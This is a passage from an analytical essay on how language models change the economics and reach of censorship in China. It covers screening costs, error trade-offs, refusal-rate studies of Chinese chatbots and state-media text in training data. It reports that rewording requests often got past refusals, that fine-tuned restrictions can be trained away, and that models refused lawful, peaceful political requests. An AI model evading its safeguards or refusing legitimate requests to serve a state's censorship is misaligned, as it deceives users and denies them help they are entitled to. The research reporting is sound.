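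Choosing a model by price alone would therefore be a mistake. A platform that paid $1.50 per million tokens instead of $0.10 would spend an extra $28,000 a day, but it would save $120,000 a day on review if the better model cut the share of posts needing review from 5 percent to 1 percent. Using both models could save even more. Screening every post with the cheap model would cost $2,000, rechecking the flagged 5 percent with the expensive one would cost $1,500, and having reviewers check the remaining 1 percent would cost $30,000.

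Outsiders can't easily establish how accurate the models are in practice, because Chinese companies reveal little about their daily censorship. The models are clearly worse in some languages. For *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026), Lopez asked models to write hate speech in languages spoken by China's minorities, and they still did so in Kazakh and Mongolian. A model that doesn't refuse to write such text may also fail to flag it, although the test didn't measure screening directly. Ryan and colleagues found that firms were advertising for reviewers who could read Uyghur and Tibetan, and that state-funded laboratories were developing models for those languages because companies see little profit in them. For minority languages like these, *r* is high, so the saving is small.

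### Leaks, sales pages and job advertisements

The best-known evidence that Chinese organisations use language models for this kind of work is a dataset that Marc Hofer of the newsletter NetAskari found on an unsecured server. China Media Project (2025), a research group, analysed a small part of it. Each entry contained an article, usually from 2024, and the same instruction telling a language model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator" and put the article into one of 38 categories for monitoring public opinion. The highest-priority categories were military matters, current affairs, and "social developments", which included emergencies and disputes over people's livelihoods. When the researchers gave the instruction to Baidu's chatbot, it returned a category in a format that other software could read.

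The files document a system that sorted articles by subject, regardless of whether they were true. The articles include bulletins that support the official line and others that have since disappeared from the Chinese internet. The system's immediate purpose was probably to select articles for someone to look at, a step that comes before censorship. Using the results to train an automated censor would be an obvious next step, but that is an inference. The server was linked to Baidu, but China Media Project could not confirm that the company had created the dataset or find out whether a regulator had ordered the categories. The dataset's size is also uncertain. Global Voices gives it as 300 gigabytes and 133,000 items, which is more than two megabytes an item. The text of an article takes up far less, so the two figures may not describe the same files.

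Xiao's report for the Australian broadcaster ABC draws on a different leak, of more than 230 pages that Chinese platforms prepared for companies managing video creators' accounts. According to the report, software scans every post first, and some reviewers must then check hundreds of posts an hour while other software tracks their speed and accuracy. The ABC also understands, without naming a source, that censors are using the material to train AI tools under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator.

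Much of what Ryan and colleagues describe comes from companies promoting their own products. Tencent claims that its system detects and blocks illegal or politically sensitive material in real time. Eefung, a smaller firm in Changsha that monitors public opinion for government and corporate clients, advertises a tool that makes writing reports more than ten times as efficient. Sales pages are good evidence that a product exists and that the seller expects demand for it, but poor evidence of how well it works. The researchers conclude that AI now does much of the work of online censorship, but that it has made the existing system faster and subtler without transforming it. People still handle satire, coded language and changes in the political line.

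If language models were replacing censors, hiring should have fallen. Batke and Edelson cite a study for the Open Technology Fund of more than 1.7 million censorship-related job advertisements from 2015 to 2022, which found no evidence that technical advances had much effect on recruitment. But the period ends just as ChatGPT appeared, so the study can't show whether language models have reduced hiring. The 2025 advertisements show that firms are still hiring, though not how many people. They also show that firms expect new reviewers to help automate the job by reporting harmless posts the software flagged, forbidden posts it missed and any new slang, so that engineers can correct the software.

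Saving money on each post doesn't necessarily reduce total spending. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law considers it unclear whether AI has significantly cut what China spends on keeping order. He cites an estimate of $198.5 billion for 2019, more than the official military budget. Ten platforms the size of the one in the example would together spend about $117 million a year on screening, less than 0.1 percent of that sum, so even free screening would not visibly change the total.

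### Who keeps the saving

Most of the saving goes to the platforms rather than the state, because under delegated censorship the platforms pay for screening. The government issues broad prohibitions and some detailed orders, and it can punish a company for illegal content even if the company didn't know the content was illegal. HRIC (2026), a digest by the group Human Rights in China, reports the publication of 718 leaked directives that the video platform LeTV received between 2017 and 2020. Yet the government doesn't give companies a complete list of what to block. Batke and Edelson point out that such a list would give companies an excuse for leaving up anything missing from it. Each company has to draw up its own rules, and it has reason to delete too much when it is unsure what is prohibited.

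This arrangement has created a market in which Baidu and Tencent sell smaller firms the screening systems they developed for their own platforms, spreading the cost of development over many customers. A small firm still can't cut its bill as far as the cost per post suggests, because it needs people to cover every shift. By the 2014 rule of two or three censors for every 50,000 users, a firm with 50,000 users would pay its censors between $840 and $2,520 a month at 2025 salaries. If those users write 50,000 posts a day, a language model can screen them all for $1 and refer 500 to a person, which is half a shift's work. But somebody also has to be available at night and on public holidays, when a forbidden post can spread just as fast. Rather than employ a censor for each shift, the firm can share one with other firms, and more than 3,000 Chinese human resources companies now supply censors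 to clients.

Regulation can also prevent a platform from saving on labour. In 2019, a Chinese industry association required video platforms to employ at least one reviewer for every 1,000 new videos a day, as China Media Project (2019) reported. At $30 a shift, that comes to 3 cents a video however good the software is, and a platform with a million new videos a day needs 1,000 reviewers. Dismissing people is risky too. A court in Hangzhou ordered a financial technology company to pay more than 260,000 yuan to a quality-control supervisor it had dismissed after AI took over the job, according to HRIC (2026). The ruling didn't concern a censor, but a platform replacing its reviewers would face the same labour law.

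When language models make censorship cheaper for platforms, the state can demand more of it. In June 2026 the Cyberspace Administration released an agreement under which platforms are to remove false or defamatory claims about companies and entrepreneurs and restrict negative business content written by AI, according to MLex's *China pushes platforms to curb misinformation on businesses, entrepreneurs* (2026). There is no evidence that cheaper software prompted the agreement. But when each check costs a fraction of a cent, a regulator can reasonably expect platforms to check more kinds of content, and platforms can no longer say they lack the staff.

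Platforms benefit from leaving some forbidden posts up, because controversy attracts users. The political scientist Blake Miller studied censored posts and company logs from Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, and found that the platform sometimes disobeyed the state's directives to keep its users interested. Better software doesn't change that motive, but it does help the state catch platforms that disobey. In 2020 the Cyberspace Administration hired an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to build a system that posts illegal material on commercial platforms and records how they respond, much as King and colleagues had done by hand. A language model could supply such a system with many varied test posts for very little money.

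This makes the price of a censor's labour an imperfect guide to *c*, the ruler's cost of blocking every message from the elite in Guriev and Treisman's model. Where platforms already pay for screening, cheaper reading lets the ruler get them to read more, but does less to reduce the ruler's own spending.

### Reading what nobody read before

Language models probably benefit a regime more by letting it read more than by reducing its spending. When people did the reading, it made sense to check popular public posts and leave most private conversation alone, but a model can read everything. Tencent's workplace software can already check nicknames, group messages and internal announcements for prohibited content. In September 2025, after a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150, a user of WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, sent a colleague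 a joke about immortality. Law recounts that the message vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. A keyword filter could have blocked that message, but only software that reads for meaning could catch the same joke in words nobody had thought to ban.

A censor's savings also don't depend on attracting readers. Publishing ten times as many posts may not bring a propagandist any more readers, but a censor who reads ten times as many can delete more of what people would have read. This is the strongest reason to expect language models to help a regime more with reading posts than with writing them.

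The saving is less secure if critics and ordinary users also write with language models, which is why Pan doubts that censors will gain overall. If the number of posts in the example doubles and the model still refers 1 percent of them, machine reading costs only $2,000 more a day, but human review costs $30,000 more. People's Daily's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported in September that a national campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts. The campaign targeted fabricated news, impersonation, vulgarity and harm to children, so the total is weak evidence about political criticism. At the prices in the example, reading 5.61 million posts would cost about $112 with a model and about $168,000 with human reviewers.

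Opponents could raise a censor's costs by writing posts that a machine finds hard to judge. At a tenth of a cent per post, $1,000 pays for a million of them. Sending them all to reviewers would double the reviewers' workload and cost the platform $30,000. But opponents would need a great many accounts to publish that much, and the platform could limit how often each one posts. It could also have the software delete doubtful posts without human review. Censors received a similar instruction in an internal memo leaked to the ABC: "Delete first. Review later." The platform would then save the 3 cents it spends on reviewing each post, but users would lose any harmless posts the software misjudged.

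## What do automated censors get wrong?

A platform that lets software delete doubtful posts spends less on reviewers but has to accept the software's mistakes. The software will flag some harmless posts (false positives) and let through some forbidden ones (false negatives). Both can hurt a regime, and reducing one usually means accepting more of the other.

### One correct removal in a hundred

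In the earlier screening example, one post in 1,000 was forbidden, and nine in ten of the posts the software flagged were harmless. That share rises as forbidden posts become rarer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only 10,000 of the day's 100 million posts are forbidden, and that the software still catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It removes 9,900 forbidden posts and about a million harmless ones, so only about 1 percent of its removals are correct. Cutting the false-flag rate to 0.1 percent raises that figure to 9 percent. For half of the removals to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only about one harmless post in 10,000.

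*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to people. If ten people in a million are real threats to the regime, a system that is 99 percent accurate will find nearly all of them but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police can ignore the alerts, which makes the system pointless, or investigate them all, which takes a lot of staff and angers the public.

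Better software can change this arithmetic by lowering the rate of false flags, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they add that no amount of processing power can. At one false flag per million harmless posts, the platform in the example would wrongly delete 100 posts a day, and 99 percent of its removals would be correct. A second check also helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If an equally accurate model rechecked every flagged post and its errors were independent, the platform would wrongly delete only about 10,000 posts a day, and half of its removals would be correct. In practice, the gain would be smaller because two models trained on similar text will often misread the same joke.

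### Strict and loose settings

A platform can choose how high a post's score must be before the software deletes it. The table shows three settings for the same software, again with invented numbers.

| Setting | Forbidden posts missed | Harmless posts removed | Share of removals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (catches 99%, wrongly flags 1%) | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Medium (catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 1,000 | 100,000 | 8% |
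| Loose (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.01%) | 4,000 | 10,000 | 38% |

The best setting depends on what each mistake costs. Let *F* be the cost to the platform of leaving a forbidden post up, and *H* the cost of deleting a harmless one. Deleting a post makes sense when the probability that it is forbidden is greater than

*H* / (*F* + *H*)

If a platform is fined $1,000 for each forbidden post it misses and loses $10 in goodwill for each post it wrongly deletes, it should delete anything with more than about a 1 percent chance of being forbidden. Most of what it deletes will then be harmless. This policy is right for the platform, but some of the anger over wrongful deletions falls on the regime.

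Strict controls punish harmless behaviour and breed grievance, while loose ones miss threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". They argue that China responds by swinging between the two, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Beijing judges local officials on whether they keep order, so the officials apply controls strictly. When the public gets angry, Beijing steps in and loosens them.

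Their main evidence comes from the pandemic. China's Health Code system gave each person a green, yellow or red status, which could decide whether they could travel or even leave home. Some people got a red code and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest over a banking scandal. Protests against the lockdowns broke out in several cities that November, and on 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began.

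These events show that people will protest against arbitrary controls on their lives, but they are weaker evidence about automated censorship. Officials in Henan turned the health codes red on purpose, so those codes were not false positives. Economic strain also helped end the lockdowns. And the government did not relax its control of speech. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves report that the authorities detained or pressured some protesters and suppressed discussion of the protests while lifting the health restrictions. A case in which wrongful deletions forced a government to loosen its censorship would support the theory better, but none of their Chinese examples shows this.

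### How much does a regime mind false positives?

In Truex's interview, Jennifer Pan argued that Chinese officials have strong incentives to avoid any false negatives and will tolerate many false positives to do so, even mass internment. She thought the public's reaction depends on how many people the mistakes affect. The lockdowns disrupted daily life for a large share of the population. If most people notice only that surveillance has reduced street crime, she didn't expect much opposition to it.

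The number of people affected by a censor's mistakes depends largely on how often it flags harmless posts. Suppose the 100 million posts in the example come from 50 million users who each write two a day. If the software wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless posts at random, 45 percent of users will lose at least one in a month. At 0.1 percent, only 6 percent will. In practice, software is more likely to misjudge people who joke about politics or write about sensitive subjects, so fewer people lose posts than if the mistakes were random, but each of them loses more. That makes a broad backlash less likely, as does the fact that losing a post is a much smaller injury than being confined to one's home.

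Margaret Roberts said in the same interview that more accurate surveillance may cause less backlash, which could make the system stronger. Language models that understand sarcasm and context could therefore help a regime by sparing people who were never a threat to it, a benefit that doesn't appear in a platform's budget.

An automated censor can often misjudge individual posts and still be good at profiling the people who write them. In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) used several real-world datasets to test an automated censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company. Its decisions differed notably from those of human censors, and they concluded that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information at scale.

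Profiling can work even with unreliable software. If the software flags half of a government critic's posts and 1 percent of everyone else's, a critic who writes 20 posts will almost certainly have at least three flagged, while only one in a thousand ordinary users with as many posts will. This works only if the mistakes are independent, which they would not be for someone whose odd sense of humour repeatedly gets their posts flagged.

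### Speech the software has never seen

In these examples, the software is assumed to stay equally accurate whatever people write. The political scientist Eddie Yang has shown that it may not, because people under repression hide what they think, which leaves censorship systems less to learn from. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. An earlier version of the paper called it the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" and reported the same main findings. The abstract of that version appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

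Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, describes how Yang tested the idea. Yang collected 10 million Weibo posts and scored them with a real political sensitivity model from an unnamed Chinese social media company, to approximate how Chinese censors' own software learns. Accuracy fell as censorship and repression increased, and it fell further in political crises, when people start saying what they had kept to themselves. Training on even many more Chinese posts made a negligible difference. Adding uncensored posts on similar subjects by Chinese-language Twitter users improved accuracy significantly.

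Suppose censorship software catches 99 percent of forbidden posts that resemble its training data and 50 percent of those that don't. On a quiet day, users write 10,000 forbidden posts, and 95 percent of them are of a familiar kind, such as complaints about a local official. The software misses about 345. During a crisis, users write a million forbidden posts, and half of them make demands that nobody had dared to publish before. The software misses 255,000. Forbidden posts have increased a hundredfold, but missed posts have increased more than 700-fold. Training the software on more posts from quiet days wouldn't have helped much, since nearly all of them would have been familiar complaints.

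The same case shows that a regime in a crisis has less reason to worry about wrongful deletions and much more reason to worry about the data its software is missing. If the software wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless posts, only 1 percent of its removals are correct on the quiet day, but 43 percent are correct during the crisis, because forbidden posts are no longer rare.

The improvement from Twitter posts means that democracies help train autocrats' censors. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) describes data flowing both ways, with censored and propagandistic text from autocracies also influencing AI built in democracies. Nathan Law is more doubtful about how much foreign posts help the censor. He cites simulations in which the added data did not make up for the bias in the domestic data, and notes that people who fear censors write differently from people who don't.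 His view is compatible with Yang's result if foreign posts close part of the gap. Law advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly and avoid the coded wordplay common inside China, so that censors can't collect examples of it.

### Models that have read the world's text

Before a censor gives a language model any instructions, its developer has already trained it on text from many countries. That text includes much of what the domestic internet lacks, such as discussions of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and criticism of Xi Jinping. This is the remedy that worked in Yang's experiment, applied on a much larger scale, so the data problem should be less serious for language models than for the software he tested.

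Repression still affects these models' training data. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, notes that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China. Baidu Baike, a government-backed online encyclopedia, has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China bans. When Yang asked ChatGPT why Mao Zedong was a great leader, it gave more praise in Chinese than in English. However, a censor only needs a model to recognise criticism, and a model that praises Mao too warmly may still be able to do that.

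Chinese developers also have to remove some of the training text that would be useful to an automated censor. Ryan and colleagues describe a national standard under which providers of generative AI must exclude any source in which more than 5 percent of the information is "illegal or undesirable". Roberts told Truex that a model censored in this way may be worse at censoring, and that DeepSeek had refused to answer or made mistakes when she used it to analyse Chinese legal documents. But a regime could screen posts with a different model from the one it offers the public, such as an open-weight model trained on uncensored text and kept on the censors' own machines.

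There is some evidence that current models censor by meaning more than by wording. Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* describes a test in which researchers asked DeepSeek hundreds of questions about labour rights. The model blocked certain meanings however they were worded. But the test concerned what a chatbot will say, and judging posts by people who are trying to hide their meaning is harder. *Automating Autocracy*, Yang's dissertation, reports experiments on commercial systems and open-source language models, and concludes that authoritarian politics both enhances and limits AI's usefulness for repression.

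Repeating the Weibo experiment with a current language model would settle much of this. Until someone does, the best guess is that language models have most of the information they need to censor old subjects, because so much has been written about them. They have much less to draw on for a brand-new slogan or a language with little text online.

### New slogans

Once a censor relies on a signal, people have a reason to stop sending it, so software trained on last month's posts goes out of date. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as a case of Goodhart's law, economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control.

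In November 2022, protesters held up blank sheets of paper. Filters had no words to match, and nearly every photograph of a blank sheet has nothing to do with protest. Nathan Law takes the protest as evidence that AI "cannot censor ideas it has never read". This was truer of older software than it is of language models, which can often work out a new pun from the posts around it. A model could also tell a demonstrator with a blank sheet from an advertisement for printer paper, but only if someone had given it information about the protests.

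A code also becomes less secret as it spreads. If a million people understand it, some of the platform's reviewers will too, so a popular code can at most delay the censors. Even a short delay matters when a slogan is spreading fast. If a slogan starts in 100 posts and the number doubles every hour, a censor who takes ten hours to react instead of six has to deal with 102,400 posts instead of 6,400.

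Language models save the time people used to spend labelling examples of a new slogan, but officials still need time to decide what to forbid. During a crisis, that decision could easily account for most of the delay, since the officials who instruct a platform may themselves be waiting for orders.

### Small languages

Automated censors struggle with minority languages because there is too little text in them. China's Ethnic Unity Law, in force since 1 July 2026, makes this shortage a bigger problem for the state. According to Lopez and Ottinger, the law requires schools to use Mandarin as the basic language of instruction and forbids parents to teach their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Platforms must also delete and report offending content, and local governments must strengthen their early warning of ethnic "risks and hazards". Amnesty International warns in *China* (2026)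 that the law could further criminalise activities that are already dangerous, such as promoting minority languages and documenting human rights abuses.

Lopez and Ottinger conclude that the law requires more policing than AI can yet do. The state has made progress in building collections of minority-language text, but the commercial models people use haven't benefited. The state's own systems for these languages are meant to cover video and audio as well as text, and Ryan and colleagues report that some are already in testing. If these systems succeed, the gap will close first where the state most wants to close it.

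Poor software doesn't necessarily give speakers of these languages more freedom. When a model can't understand a language, it can't tell which posts are more likely to be forbidden, so the platform must treat them all alike. With the $1,000 fine and $10 of lost goodwill from the earlier example, the platform minimizes its costs by leaving every post up if fewer than about 1 percent of posts in that language are forbidden, and by deleting every post if more are. A law that forbids more kinds of speech raises that percentage, making deletion more likely to be the cheaper policy. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but it suggests that false positives could be the bigger problem for a Uyghur speaker, even though the software misses many forbidden posts.

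### What the ruler doesn't find out

An automated censor can also leave the ruler worse informed even when it works perfectly, a problem Wintrobe described long before language models. Farrell lists some ways regimes try to get around this problem, including petition systems and opinion polls that only officials may read.

Another way is to leave some criticism alone. The political scientist Peter Lorentzen argues that a regime can gain from letting journalists expose corrupt local officials, as long as it tightens censorship when public discontent makes bad news dangerous. Weibo once gave China's rulers a lot of this kind of information. Qin, Stromberg and Wu, in *The Political Economy of Social Media in China*, studied 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 and found millions that discussed explicit corruption allegations, protests and strikes. They concluded that social media were effective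 for monitoring officials. Tolerating the posts also had a drawback, because strikes and protests were more common where people used Weibo more, although large-scale conflicts were not.

Local complaints are a source of information for the central government, and many used to stay up because nobody had time to remove them. Cheap screening lets a platform check every post, and a platform that risks a fine for missing something may delete complaints the central government would have wanted to see.

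In a 2022 Foreign Affairs article, Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued that machine learning would make such blind spots worse. Biased software tends to reinforce its own bias, and autocracies have fewer critics who are free to point this out. Censorship software could easily develop such a loop. If the platform deletes doubtful posts and then treats every deletion as an example of forbidden speech, the next version of the software will delete more posts like them. If reviewers see only flagged posts, they also never learn what the software missed. Farrell later described the article's arguments as plausibility claims, and he regards Yang's experiment as the first serious evidence for them. The experiment shows that repression makes the software less accurate, but not that the errors grow from one version to the next.

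Officials distort the data as well. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that local authorities hide incidents when the centre demands stability, and exaggerate threats to look diligent when it demands vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software also have reasons to overstate its reliability. A ruler who sees the result as a precise score on a screen may trust it more than the same official's written report. Such distortion also happens in democracies. Liu and boyd (2026) studied a street-level government agency in China and the US Census Bureau in *The State's Politics of "Fake Data"*, and found people in both negotiating between accuracy and what their organisation needed. Autocracies, however, have fewer outsiders who can check the numbers.

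If the software summarised complaints for the central government before deleting them, the government could still find out which county's drinking water is poisoned, and local officials would have less chance to hide the problem. But this depends on people continuing to complain, and someone whose last three posts about the water were deleted, with no reply and no repairs, has little reason to write another.

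## Can a regime control what chatbots say?

If censors remove someone's complaint about the water, that person can still ask a chatbot whether the water is safe. As people take such questions to language models instead of newspapers or social media, a regime has to control the models' answers as well as people's posts. Controlling the answers could be much cheaper, because a few companies run the models that millions of people use.

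### Fewer sources to control

In Truex's interview, Roberts described a recentralisation of information. Before cable television, people got their news from a handful of channels, which were easy to co-opt. The internet multiplied the sources, and language models may be reducing them again, because most people use the best models and only a few companies make those. China can block ChatGPT and control the models that remain. People with technical skills can still reach foreign models, but Roberts expects most people to use DeepSeek. She doesn't know how long the recentralisation will last, because more competition between companies would weaken it.

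She applies the logic of Edmond's result, that more sources usually weaken a regime, to a fall in the number of sources. If people who used to read dozens of outlets consult one chatbot instead, the regime has only one source to manipulate, and manipulating it is more valuable if people think the chatbot is accurate.

By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered with China's Cyberspace Administration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. Many are probably specialised products built on the same few models. If so, the regime has few models to control but many companies to supervise.

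In Guriev and Treisman's model, an informed elite knows how well the ruler is performing, and the ruler has to bribe or censor each member of it. The public could learn the same information from an uncensored chatbot, but a chatbot company that wants to stay in business will censor its own product at its own expense.

### Where the controls sit

Developers already train models to withhold instructions for making bombs. Ball and Hackemann (2026) point out in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that the same methods work on political subjects. The table lists the main layers of control.

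| Layer | What the developer does | Difficulty of changing it | Effect on a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes unwanted text before training | Very high, because the model needs retraining | The information is missing |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further to refuse, or to give approved answers | Moderate | The restrictions remain, but others can train them away |
| Hidden instructions | Adds rules to every conversation | Low | None |
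| Filters in the app | Runs separate software that blocks questions or deletes answers | Low | None |

Chinese companies start by removing problematic material from the training data and compiling lists of forbidden keywords, according to press reports that Ball and Hackemann cite. The state also supplies approved text, such as the "mainstream values corpus" that the People's Daily has developed for training. But the training data is too large for developers to find every unwelcome passage, and a model can produce a forbidden claim that was never in the data, so developers need the later layers too.

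In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied the filters in the apps. In March 2025 they asked five services 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and repeated each test five times. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and the services, which let them see material the apps hid from users.

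Of the 240 versions of the questions, Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 at least once. Moonshot's Kimi blocked 117, DeepSeek 88, Alibaba's Qwen 62, and ByteDance's Doubao only 14. These figures exclude refusals by the models themselves, so Doubao may have been stricter than it looks.

The filters worked at up to three points: when the question arrived, after the chatbot had searched the web, and while it was answering. They blocked questions very consistently but answers erratically. They blocked answers to 349 queries at least once in five attempts, but did so all five times for only 29 of them.

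In one test, Qwen correctly answered the question "Who is the leader of China?", and the app then replaced the answer with a content warning. Blocking even a correct answer that names Xi Jinping can make sense for a company that would lose far more from a forbidden answer than from a needless refusal.

Users can sometimes watch a chatbot's answer appear and then vanish, which is a drawback for the regime. Roberts's work on visible censorship suggests that some of them would then look for the answer elsewhere. Restrictions inside the model are harder to notice, because a user who gets a bland answer has nothing to compare it with.

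### What the law requires

China delegates the censorship of chatbots to the companies that provide them, as it does with social media. The main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023 and which Pan and Xu describe in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Chatbots must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Providers must use lawful training data, screen out illegal content and retrain models that produce it. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch.

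Ball and Hackemann note that the Cyberspace Administration reportedly makes providers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives safe answers. Providers also need 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. After a campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that one developer, BaiChuan, had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their political filters. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025) reports that the government formalised rules on chatbot training in November 2025 after working on them with AI companies.

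Ball and Hackemann also cite reports that Russia, Belarus, Iran, Vietnam and Thailand, among others, have intervened in AI models or tried to develop models that follow the government's line. These governments can copy China's rules more easily than they can build an AI industry like China's. A state without strong AI companies has to adapt someone else's open-weight model or let its citizens use foreign chatbots. Adapting a Chinese model doesn't necessarily give the state the censorship it wants, because Chinese developers have built in China's political restrictions.

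### How often Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in up to 100 separate conversations. They took the subjects from events that China had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They tested most of the models in 2023, and DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025.

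When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent.

Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. All models produce some false statements, so censorship could explain only the difference, and some of that may come from gaps in what DeepSeek had learned.

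Pan and Xu checked whether something other than regulation could explain the refusals. If Chinese training text were the main cause, switching to English should have removed most of the difference between Chinese and American models. Refusals fell in English, but by much less than the difference between the two groups. If Chinese models were just less capable, they should have done badly on the 30 less sensitive questions too, but the gap on those was much smaller. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. However, one early model from an academic background is weak evidence of the law's effect, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

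### The same petition in Canada and China

Tests of more recent models show which requests the restrictions target. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only the place names and the word for the government. Kimi drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers moved the same petition to China, Kimi declined to help and pointed the user to official channels.

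The four main Chinese models refused 86 percent of English-language requests set in China, 24 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of those set in invented places. The experiment didn't include other autocracies, but it suggests that the Russian or Iranian government would have to add most of its own restrictions if it adopted a Chinese model.

The researchers also varied whether a request supported or criticised the government, and whether it only expressed an opinion or helped organise other people. The next table shows the Chinese models' refusal rates, averaged over all three settings.

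| Request | Expresses an opinion | Organises other people |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 24% | 54% |
| Criticises the government | 42% | 66% |

The models refused requests to organise people in support of the government more often than requests to criticise it. The social media censors that King and colleagues studied in 2014 also cared more about gatherings than about criticism. But they let a lot of harsh criticism through, while the models refused 42 percent of requests for criticism alone. Three of the four models could tell criticism from organising, correctly labelling such criticism as not organising anyone 95 percent of the time.

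Counting only refusals can understate how restricted models are. In Chinese, 23 percent of the political responses avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2 percent in English. This is partly why the gap in outright refusals between requests set in China and those set abroad was about 42 percentage points smaller in Chinese than in English. Rewording a request often got past a refusal.

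A broader comparison, using requests to help with abuses such as rigging an election, was inconclusive. American models often refused these requests too. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18 points wider for these requests than for similarly harmful non-political ones. But with only eight models, that difference could easily be chance, and it disappeared when GPT-4o and Gemini were excluded. The evidence that Chinese models protect China's government is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are more cautious about politics in general.

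### State media in the training data

A regime can also influence chatbots it does not control. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) use six linked studies to trace how this happens in *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature.

They collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had either scripted for newspapers or distributed through Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political philosophy. They looked for long passages from these articles in CulturaX, a public dataset of web text for training language models. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of the dataset. That was about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. For some political leaders and institutions, almost a quarter of the documents that mentioned them matched. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government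 or news sites, so a filter that removed those sites would miss most of the state's text.

The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude don't publish their training data. But when the researchers gave these companies' models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, the models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of them, which suggests that their training data included the text.

The team tested whether such text changes a model's answers by training Llama 2, an open-weight model with little Chinese in its original data, on additional articles. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had less effect. The original model described China as an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles,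 it described China as a democracy.

The effect was strongest in Chinese, so the researchers asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese one more favourable to the government 75 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions unrelated to China. When another model was the judge, it rated the Chinese answer more favourable 84 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus. These percentages show how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a small but consistent difference in tone could produce them.

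The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of its language's speakers. The less free a country's media, the more the models favoured its government when answering in the local language instead of English. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the test with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries, as they report in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. Other differences between the countries might contribute to the pattern, so the Chinese case study matters.

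Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been unintentional. Governments wrote the propaganda for people, and developers later collected it along with the rest of the web. State media have an advantage because they are usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge. A regime whose language is rarely spoken elsewhere should benefit most. Cuba's government should benefit less, because it shares Spanish with many countries where the press can criticise it. Censorship also helps a regime by removing critical articles that would otherwise balance the propaganda.

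A regime that has already paid for propaganda at home gets some influence over foreign chatbots at no extra cost, a saving that Guriev and Treisman's model doesn't include. People who read the chatbots' answers can no longer tell who wrote the original text.

### American models and other countries' laws

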